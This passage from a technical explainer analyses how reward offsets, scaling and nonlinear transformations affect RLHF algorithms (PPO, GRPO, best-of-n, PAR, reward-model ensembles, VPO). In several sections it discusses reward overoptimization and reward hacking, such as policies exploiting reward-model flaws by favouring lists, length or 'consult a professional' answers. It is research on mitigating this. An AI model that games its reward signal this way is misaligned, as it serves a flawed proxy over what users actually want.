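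One of the five algorithms in that study was proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for training language models on a reward model's scores. PPO is a policy gradient method whose baseline is a learned value function V(x), a network that predicts the reward of the policy's responses to a prompt. It also clips each update, so once a response has become, say, 20% more or less probable than before, PPO stops pushing its probability further in that direction.

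Wu and colleagues prove that PPO is not invariant to per-prompt offsets if V starts from the same values. Suppose that for the earlier prompt, the good response gets a reward of 2, the bad one gets 0, and V predicts the average of 1.

| Offset | V(x) | Advantage of the good response | Advantage of the bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 100, before V adapts | 1 | 101 | 99 |
| 100, after V adapts | 101 | 1 | −1 |
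| −100, before V adapts | 1 | −99 | −101 |

With an offset of 100, PPO at first makes whichever response it samples more probable, including the bad one. With an offset of −100, it makes whichever response it samples less probable. The bandits showed the same committal and non-committal behaviour. Clipping limits the size of each change but not its direction, which depends on the sign of the advantage.

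If V had also started 100 higher, the updates would have been the same as without the offset. Adding an offset to the reward is therefore equivalent to starting V at a different value, as in Wiewiora's result. The value function can learn a constant shared by all prompts fairly easily. Per-prompt offsets are harder, because V has to predict a different number for each prompt, including prompts it has never seen. Any part of the offsets it can't predict remains as noise in the advantages.

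PPO usually treats every token as an action and spreads the final reward backwards over the response. If V has not adapted, the last token's advantage contains the whole offset, and the share is multiplied by λγ for each step back from the end, where λ is a setting of the algorithm. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a token ten places before the end gets 60% of the offset, and one a hundred places before gets 0.6%. The offset therefore also changes how the update treats different parts of the same response.

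Wu and colleagues propose an invariant alternative, pairwise proximal policy optimization (P3O). It samples two responses to each prompt and multiplies the update by the difference between their rewards, so the offset cancels and no value function is needed. DPO is also invariant. This holds even when Wu and colleagues run it with a reward model, because they sample two responses and label the first as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), which depends only on the difference.

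The researchers compared P3O with PPO on question answering, using Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated P3O's responses better than PPO's 57.0% of the time. P3O reached an average reward of −0.30, against −0.61 for PPO, but moved further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 9.8 against 7.0. At equal KL divergence, P3O's reward was still higher. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O, which if anything favours PPO. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because P3O also treats the whole response as one action and has no value function that could be wrong.

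### Subtracting a group average

Two other methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), sample several responses to the same prompt and subtract a baseline from each reward. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the whole group, and RLOO's is the average reward of the other responses. If four responses to the example prompt have rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0, the advantages after subtracting the group average are 1, 1, −1 and −1. RLOO gives 1.33, 1.33, −1.33 and −1.33, which are the same values multiplied by 4/3.

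Adding C(x) to the rewards also raises each average by C(x), so the offset cancels exactly when the average is subtracted. This holds from the first update because no value function has to adapt. However, developers have to generate several responses per prompt, and a group whose responses all receive the same reward provides no learning signal.

Standard GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, contrasts group-level methods with REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole batch of prompts. The paper's formula for batch normalization takes both the mean and the standard deviation from all responses to all prompts.

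Suppose a batch contains two prompts with two responses each. Prompt 1 has rewards of 2 and 0. Prompt 2 has rewards of 10.02 and 10, which differ little but share a large offset.

| Procedure | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 and 0 | 10.02 and 10 |
| Subtract group mean | 1 and −1 | 0.01 and −0.01 |
| Subtract group mean, divide by group standard deviation | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
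| Subtract batch mean, divide by batch standard deviation | −0.77 and −1.21 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| Subtract group mean, divide by batch standard deviation | 1.41 and −1.41 | 0.014 and −0.014 |

Normalizing rewards over the whole batch removes a constant shared by all prompts but not a separate offset for each. Sampling either response to prompt 1, even the good one, makes that response less probable, while sampling either response to prompt 2 makes it more probable. Over many samples these effects would largely cancel, as in the bandit, but in a single batch they add noise to the update.

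Subtracting the group mean removes the offsets. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the relative size of the differences, so prompt 1 still counts a hundred times as much as prompt 2. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation instead makes the two prompts count equally.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group normalization makes GRPO invariant to positive scaling as well as to offsets. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, shows that multiplying all rewards for one prompt by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. The normalization also gives every group whose rewards are not all equal the same total weight in the update, measured by the sum of squared advantages. If the algorithm divides by the batch's standard deviation instead, a group's weight is proportional to its share of the variance in rewards.

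Equal weight is a problem when the differences in a group are mostly noise. If one of eight responses scores higher than the other seven, which are tied, its advantage is 2.47 and each of theirs is −0.35, whether the lead is 1 or 0.001. A lead of 0.001 may come from an error in the reward, but the policy learns from it as if that response were correct and the other seven were wrong.

This can't happen when rewards are only 0 or 1, as they are for many mathematics tasks. With eight responses, the standard deviation of a group that contains both right and wrong answers is between 0.354 and 0.535, so group normalization can change the relative scale of two such groups by at most a factor of 1.51. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) trained agents on mathematics, computer terminal and control tasks, and compared GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The mean scores differed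 by no more than 0.003 at every batch size, except in one version of Pendulum, a control task. In that version, returns from some starting positions barely varied, but normalization gave those positions as much weight as those where the agent had the most to learn, and the normalized version did worse.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by each prompt's reward standard deviation, which gives each prompt something like its own learning rate. Its theory, which assumes exact gradients, predicts faster convergence as long as the prompts that still provide a learning signal differ from each other. It predicts little gain when only a few similar prompts remain.

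With two responses per prompt, the division discards everything except which response has the higher reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that a lead of 0.01 then produces the same update as a lead of 10. The paper studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. In one case with four responses, the division moved the probability at which training settles from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained model with 9 billion parameters ended at 0.695, close to the predicted 0.686. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the division made little difference with two responses and gave slightly worse results with four.

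*SeeUPO* (2026) makes a similar distinction between scaling a whole batch and scaling each prompt separately. Subtracting one constant from all advantages in a batch and dividing them by another leaves the optimum of its idealized policy update unchanged, so its convergence guarantee still holds. Group normalization divides by a different number for each prompt, which invalidates the proof. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, using a different scale for each prompt also changes which policy is best.

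## Rescaled and transformed rewards, and overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a learned reward so far that the true reward it stands for falls. A per-prompt offset can't cause this by itself, but a nonlinear transformation of the reward can make the offset matter. The scale of the reward affects how far the optimization goes.

### A curve that rises and then falls

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model misjudges. Liu and colleagues point out that such responses can exist even if the model fits the comparison data well. The policy can end up producing repetitive or wordy answers that score well but that people dislike.

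Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a smaller model, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the score the larger model gave. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

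The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

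Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. The true reward then rises half as much as the learned reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that at least some of the error must take another form.

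KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same gain. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can also overstate the true value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

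*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. But not every imperfect reward produces a peak. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an analysis in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

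Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed, developers have M comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at most

√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

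where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. So K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

To test this, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, and tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from √(log M). The theory also explains why gains level off but not why they fall, because the learned reward in the proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and maximizing that more strongly can't lower the true reward on average.

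### Why an offset is not enough

If the learned reward equals the true reward plus C(x), with no other error, best-of-n still returns the response with the highest true reward, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. The expected true reward of that response never falls as n grows. Wahi makes this point for a constant offset, and it also holds when the offset varies by prompt.

The exact KL-regularized policy doesn't depend on the offset either. If we weaken the penalty, the policy's average reward rises at a rate

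d E[r] / d(1/β) = Var(r),

where the variance is over the policy's own responses. A variance can't be negative, so optimizing the true reward more strongly never lowers it, and neither does optimizing the true reward plus an offset. Overoptimization therefore requires errors in the differences between responses to the same prompt. (An offset can still disturb a training algorithm that works from samples, as it does with PPO.)

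The difference between average learned and average true reward is therefore a poor measure of overoptimization. If the learned reward is 100 too high for every response, the difference is 100 even without any overoptimization. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the difference has grown since the starting policy, which removes the offset but still depends on the unit of reward. Gao and colleagues similarly shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. One shift per reward model is enough here even if the offset varies by prompt, because all the policies answer the same prompts and so have the same average offset.

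### Scale and the strength of the penalty

Under a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ, because the best policy depends only on the ratio r/β. The two-response example from the section on per-prompt offsets has rewards of 2 and 0, β = 1 and equal reference probabilities. The best policy there gives the better response 88% of the time, and tripling the rewards raises this to 99.8%.

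This is harmless if the rewards are right. But suppose there is also a rare third response that the reward model overrates, with a true reward of −2 and a learned reward of 4. The reference policy gives this response 0.1% of the time and the other two equally often. The table shows the best policy for different values of λ, with both averages in the original units.

| λ | Share of the third response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
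|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.79 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 2.16 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 45% | 2.89 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 98% | 3.96 | −1.91 |

This is the usual curve, and λ determines the position on it. Adding the same offset to all three learned rewards doesn't change the policy or its true reward in any row.

Developers can also increase the effective scale by periodically replacing the reference policy with the trained policy during training. Each new round gives the optimal policy another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds have the same exact solution as one round with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this result and tests it. The learned reward behaved as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with new references than with a lower β. Training runs with the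 same theoretical optimum can therefore produce policies of different quality.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early: it changed how far the policy moved but not how much true reward it got at a given distance. They warn that this could depend on the training settings. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, and they expected the scale of the reward to have little effect in those runs because their optimizer adapts its steps to the size of the gradients.

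### Where the scale of a learned reward comes from

Human comparisons determine the scale of a reward only if we assume how noisy people's choices are. With a noise scale s, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this formula from a more general model, and the Bradley–Terry model is the case s = 1. If people choose the good response 88% of the time, the data fit any of these assumptions equally well:

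| Assumed noise scale s | Difference in reward | Share of the good response under the best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |

Developers who always set s to 1 will therefore learn smaller reward differences from noisier annotators. At the same β, the policy then moves less, even if the annotators have the same underlying preferences.

DPO has the same ambiguity. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), DPO's β is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the annotators' noise scale. A β of 0.1 could mean a penalty strength of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a penalty strength of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2.

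The same problem arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), where each person weights several rewards differently. Multiplying all the weights and the noise scale by the same number changes no choice probability, so the paper requires the weights to sum to 1. The noise scale can then be estimated from the choices, provided the comparisons vary enough across the rewards.

If the labels contain no noise, the data don't limit the scale. A reward model that orders every pair correctly can always lower its loss by making the differences between rewards larger. Gao and colleagues had such labels, because their 6-billion-parameter model always preferred the response it scored higher. They therefore rescaled the learned rewards afterwards to match preference probabilities on a separate set of comparisons.

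### Best-of-n needs only the order

Best-of-n does not depend on the scale of the rewards, because it uses them only to find the highest one. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves its choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs for each prompt. With two equally likely responses, best-of-3 returns the better one 87.5% of the time, whether the rewards are 2 and 0, 6 and 0, or 2 and −1,000.

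Best-of-n can still overoptimize, but the number of samples, rather than the scale of the reward, determines how strongly it optimizes. When the third response, which fools the reward model, is included, the average true reward is 1.94 for best-of-16 and −0.53 for best-of-1,000. No increasing transformation of the learned reward would change either number.

We can get the same invariance under a KL penalty by replacing each reward with its rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that a response beats a random response from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. In the two-response example, this gives 0.75 for the good response and 0.25 for the bad one, whatever the original rewards. The rank is thus a representative of a much larger class, which contains every reward function that orders the responses to each prompt the same way.

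But training with a KL penalty depends on reward differences, so developers still have to choose how to turn ranks into rewards. With β = 1, using the ranks themselves as rewards leads to a policy that gives the good response 62% of the time. Using their logarithms leads to 75%, the same as best-of-2. Balashankar and colleagues choose the transformation to suit how developers will use the model, such as by sampling several answers and keeping the best. They report win-rate gains of up to 3–8% under such procedures, and also find that using ranks reduces reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

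The choice matters less when the penalty is weak. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a family of transformations of such ranks, the best policies under any two of them approach each other as β goes to 0. These policies all then concentrate on the top-ranked responses.

Transforming the reward can also have the same effect as changing the penalty. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's responses, while the "forward" version averages over the reference policy's. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that using the forward penalty gives the same best policy as keeping the usual penalty and applying a certain increasing transformation to the reward. This transformation stretches the differences between high rewards, whereas researchers trying to limit overoptimization have mostly compressed them.

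### How a nonlinear transformation makes the offset matter

One way to compress high rewards is to replace r with log σ(r). When r is far below 0, log σ(r) is almost equal to r, so differences in reward stay almost the same. When r is far above 0, log σ(r) is close to 0, so differences nearly disappear.

The transformation always bends at 0, but the comparisons don't determine where 0 is. If we add an offset C to the rewards 2 and 0 before the transformation, with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by σ(2 + C)/σ(C).

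| Offset C | Factor without transformation | Factor with log σ(r + C) | Share of the better response after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 88% |
| 0 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.006 | 50.1% |

With the transformation, an offset of −5 barely changes the policy, while an offset of 5 removes nearly all the incentive to prefer the better response.

Even with the offset fixed, a nonlinear transformation that keeps the order of individual responses changes the order of some lotteries over them, and a policy is such a lottery. For example, a policy that gives responses with rewards 3 and −0.5 with equal probability has an average reward of 1.25, which is higher than that of a policy that always gives a response with reward 1. After applying log σ, the averages are −0.51 and −0.31, so the second policy is better.

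### Centring on a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the goal of sampling responses that are "good". They want a policy of the form

π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β) / Z(x).

This is the best policy under the usual KL penalty if the reward is log P(good | x, y). To connect it with a Bradley–Terry reward model, they call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The probability of this is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference response's reward, so the transformed reward is

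log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

An offset C(x) raises both rewards by the same amount and cancels before the transformation.

The transformation strongly reduces the incentive to improve responses that are already good. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, the best policy under the original rewards with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

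Centring removes the arbitrary offset, but the result still depends on the choice of reference response. In the two-response example, the good response gets a 64% share if the bad response is the reference, and 81% if the good response is the reference. Neither share changes with the offset, and we can't determine from the comparisons which reference sets the right threshold.

Wang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at the reward of a good answer the language model can achieve, in a range where they trust the reward model. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they wanted a response better than 85% of the starting model's own. To calculate this threshold, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

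#### Adding rewards as a logical "and"

The transformation also gives the sum of several rewards a meaning. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that a response is good in every respect. This assumes that the judgments are independent given the prompt and response. If two reward models measured the same property, for example, the sum would count it twice.

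Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of original rewards, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The responses have equal original rewards because a very high score on one property makes up for a poor score on the other. With the transformed rewards and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the balanced response by 1.8.

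Developers choose thresholds instead of weights. If one property has a low threshold, its reward saturates early, so training concentrates on the other property.

#### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which contain 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons respectively. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with PPO. For each reward, they tried several strengths of the KL penalty and compared policies at equal KL divergence.

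This matters because the transformation changes the scale of the reward as well as its shape. Reaching similar divergences took a weaker penalty with the transformed rewards: for helpfulness, β ran from about 0.02 to 0.14, against 0.09 to 0.29 for the original rewards. A comparison at equal β would partly have measured the difference in scale.

Policies trained on the transformed reward did better at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and PaLM 2 as a judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller one, so it could share some of its errors, but PaLM 2 is a more independent check. At matched divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. It also made the policy less likely to use two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult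 a professional.

For helpfulness and harmlessness together, the baseline was a weighted sum of the original rewards, using the best of nine weights. The sum of the transformed rewards beat it with both PPO and best-of-k, for k up to 191. Transforming a single reward can't affect best-of-k, but transforming two rewards before adding them can change which response has the highest total. The gains with best-of-k, and with PPO at low KL divergence, probably come from the logical "and", since there is little opportunity to exploit the reward models in either case. At high divergence, the untransformed rewards led to reward hacking and the gap became much larger.

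The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as expected. The log-sigmoid alone, with each prompt's arbitrary zero as the threshold, did worse than the original reward.

### Bounded, centred rewards

The log-sigmoid limits high rewards but still lets low ones fall without limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound the reward on both sides. (Their "shaping" means transforming the reward, not adding a potential.) Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

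σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

averaged over one or more responses from the reference policy. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response.

PAR is steepest when the new response is about as good as the reference, which is where training starts. Without centring, a large offset in either direction moves the rewards to a flatter part of the curve. For rewards of 2 and 0, the difference after transformation is 0.38 with no offset, 0.04 with an offset of −5 and 0.006 with an offset of 5. In experiments, the uncentred version did much worse than PAR. Using a single reference response worked about as well as using ten.

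Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO and compared several methods after one pass through the data. The table gives each method's length-adjusted win rate against the model before PPO, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid, following Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
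| Reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse of the original reward but left the model slightly worse than before by this measure. Without the adjustment for length, its win rate was 53.8%. These results don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who tuned the penalty and compared policies at equal KL divergence. Fu and colleagues list a single KL coefficient, 0.005, for these runs, so the rewards differ in effective scale as well as shape.

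Results from two of the other methods suggest that scale matters a great deal. Standardizing and min–max rescaling are both linear at any given step, so neither compresses high rewards relative to low ones. But min–max rescaling puts all rewards between 0 and 1, which makes the differences between them several times smaller and so strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Standardizing collapsed, while min–max rescaling came close to PAR. The running statistics also change during training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it is consistent with a separate experiment in which raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

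Two other results support PAR. Its win rate held steady during a second pass of training, while those of min–max rescaling and WARM declined. The reward model's predicted win rates matched an outside judge's only up to about 0.8, which is a reason to give little weight to differences above that level.

Bounding the reward doesn't limit the exact solution much when the penalty is this weak. Rewards between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 but e²⁰⁰ when β is 0.005. PAR's benefit must therefore come largely from how training proceeds. Fu and colleagues' own explanation is that large rewards make it hard for PPO's value function to learn, and that its errors lead to overly aggressive updates.

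Their later tests support this. With PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B eventually fell sharply under the original reward but remained stable under PAR. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value function and removes differences in scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate ended near 62% with PAR and 52% with the original reward, but both had declined while the learned reward rose. On Qwen3-4B, the original reward did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84% against 81%.

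PAR did little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly kept performance high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before performance fell. Fu and colleagues tested it only on conversational data, where DPO was often as good or better, and they don't determine how quickly the transformed reward should level off.

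## Combining reward models and comparing prompts

A per-prompt offset cancels when we use one reward model to compare two responses to the same prompt. It may not cancel when developers combine the scores of several reward models, favour reward functions with a high achievable value, or compare scores across prompts. These operations need a common zero point, which human comparisons don't determine.

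### Taking the minimum of several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into a single score. If the models make different mistakes, a bad response that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. A cautious developer might therefore use the lowest score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

Suppose model A scores two responses 2 and 0, and model B scores them 0 and 1. Each response's minimum score across the two models is 0, so the responses tie. The table shows what happens if we add a constant to a model's scores, which doesn't change how well that model fits the comparisons.

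| Shift | Model A | Model B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Add 10 to B | 2 and 0 | 10 and 11 | 2 and 0 |
| Subtract 10 from B | 2 and 0 | −10 and −9 | −10 and −9 |
| Each model's scores sum to zero | 1 and −1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and −1 |
| Zero for the first response | 0 and −2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and −2 |
| Zero for the second response | 2 and 0 | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 |

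Adding 10 to B's scores makes the minimum equal to A's scores, and subtracting 10 makes it equal to B's shifted scores. The last three rows use ordinary centring conventions, but the first response wins under two of them and the second wins under the other. Giving one response a score of zero in every model favours that response, because another response can then have a higher minimum only if every model prefers it.

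With two models, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the minimum, so it has the same problem. The median also has this problem. Suppose a third model, C, scores the responses 1 and 0, so that two of the three models prefer the first response. If we add 10 to A's scores and subtract 10 from C's, B's score is the middle one for both responses, so the median favours the second response.

Ranking responses by their mean score doesn't depend on the offsets. In the example, the responses have means of 1 and 0.5. Adding 10 to B's scores raises both means by 5, which is another per-prompt offset and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking does depend on the scale of each model. If we triple B's original scores, the means become 1 and 1.5, and the second response wins.

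Offsets can decide the outcome only if the models rank the responses differently. If every model scores the first response higher, its minimum, median and mean scores are also higher, whatever the offsets. Models can also give very different scores and still agree on how the responses compare. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 12 and 10. The standard deviation is 5 for each response, but both models score the first response 2 points higher, and the comparisons determine only this difference. A developer who used the standard deviation to find prompts on which the models are uncertain would wrongly flag this one. To avoid this, the developer could compare the models' rankings, or subtract each model's average score for the prompt before computing the standard deviation.

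### Experiments with ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used the pair-sum penalty to align their reward models before combining them. The penalty pulls the two rewards in each compared pair towards a sum of zero, which puts a model's zero near the midpoint between them. All models for a task were trained on the same comparisons, so their zeros lie near the midpoints of the same pairs. On new prompts, the zeros match only to the extent that the models generalize in the same way. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't need the penalty because the labels fix the zero.

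The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing factually consistent summaries. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

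On held-out data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time in both the Reddit and the dialogue task. Offsets can't explain this, because they don't affect which response a model scores highest. The models' rankings of responses to the same prompt also diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

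Ensembles of five models did better than single models. The table gives the win rate against the starting policy for best-of-n on Reddit summaries, using the largest reward models and the mean score.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. PaLM 2, which had not seen the data, also rated single models significantly worse than ensembles. With best-of-n, its ratings showed a significant advantage for ensembles built from different pretraining runs on Reddit summaries but not in dialogue.

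Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although it slightly outperformed the mean with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. The mean doesn't require the reward models to share a zero point, so most of the benefit of these ensembles didn't depend on aligning the offsets.

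Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and overoptimization appeared. The larger reward model's score fell during training for many single reward models and many ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. For ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, it fell only with the smallest reward models. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did.

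Some failures affected every model in an ensemble. In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Aligning the zeros can't prevent such failures, because all the models give high rewards to the same flawed responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy moves far from the training data.

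Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization. The earlier work used synthetic labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones and also looked for specific flaws in the responses. Later researchers reduced the compute that ensembles need, either by training small add-ons to a shared model or by averaging the weights of several models. Averaging weights produces a single reward model with one offset per prompt, so there are no scores to align. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both approaches start from one pretraining run, which makes the models less varied.

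### Optimism and pessimism about the learned reward

Another way to handle uncertainty about the reward is to choose deliberately among the reward functions that fit the data. A developer who can collect more comparisons may prefer an optimistic choice, under which some policy achieves a high value. The policy then produces responses that might be very good, and new comparisons correct the reward if those responses are not. A fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction, so a pessimistic choice is safer.

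Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both ideas into one objective. Let ℓ(r) be the Bradley–Terry loss and J∗(r) the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy achieves under r. The method minimizes

- ℓ(r) − α · J∗(r) for optimism
- ℓ(r) + α · J∗(r) for pessimism,

where α sets the strength of the preference. As noted earlier, an offset can raise J∗ without changing the loss. With α = 0.1, for example, adding 100 to every reward lowers the optimistic objective by 10, and adding 1,000 lowers it by 100, so the objective has no minimum. The pessimistic objective has the same problem with negative offsets.

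To solve this, Cen and colleagues require the average reward of a fixed calibration policy to be zero. This constrains only the average over all prompts, so the offsets of individual prompts can still vary. If one prompt's offset rises by 10 and an equally common prompt's offset falls by 10, the objective doesn't change.

The calibration policy also makes the method practical. From the derivation of DPO, we know that

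r(x, y) − β · log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β · log Z(x),

where π_r is the best policy for r. The right-hand side is the same for every response. Its average over prompts is J∗(r), and we can compute this average with responses from any policy, including the calibration policy. The average of r is then zero by definition, which leaves

J∗(r) = −β · E[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

with y drawn from the calibration policy. A high value therefore means that π_r gives the calibration policy's responses a low probability. Training uses the DPO loss plus one extra term, which pushes the policy away from the calibration policy in the optimistic version and pulls it towards the calibration policy in the pessimistic one.

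The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a prompt with one good and one bad response. Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives each response half the time, and people compare the two many times, preferring the good one in 88.1% of comparisons. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the good response when α is 0.1 and ℓ is the average loss per comparison.

| Calibration policy | Optimistic | Plain DPO | Pessimistic |
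|---|---|---|---|
| Each response half the time | 92.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| Always the good response | 86.8% | 88.1% | 89.2% |
| Always the bad response | 97.9% | 88.1% | 80.1% |

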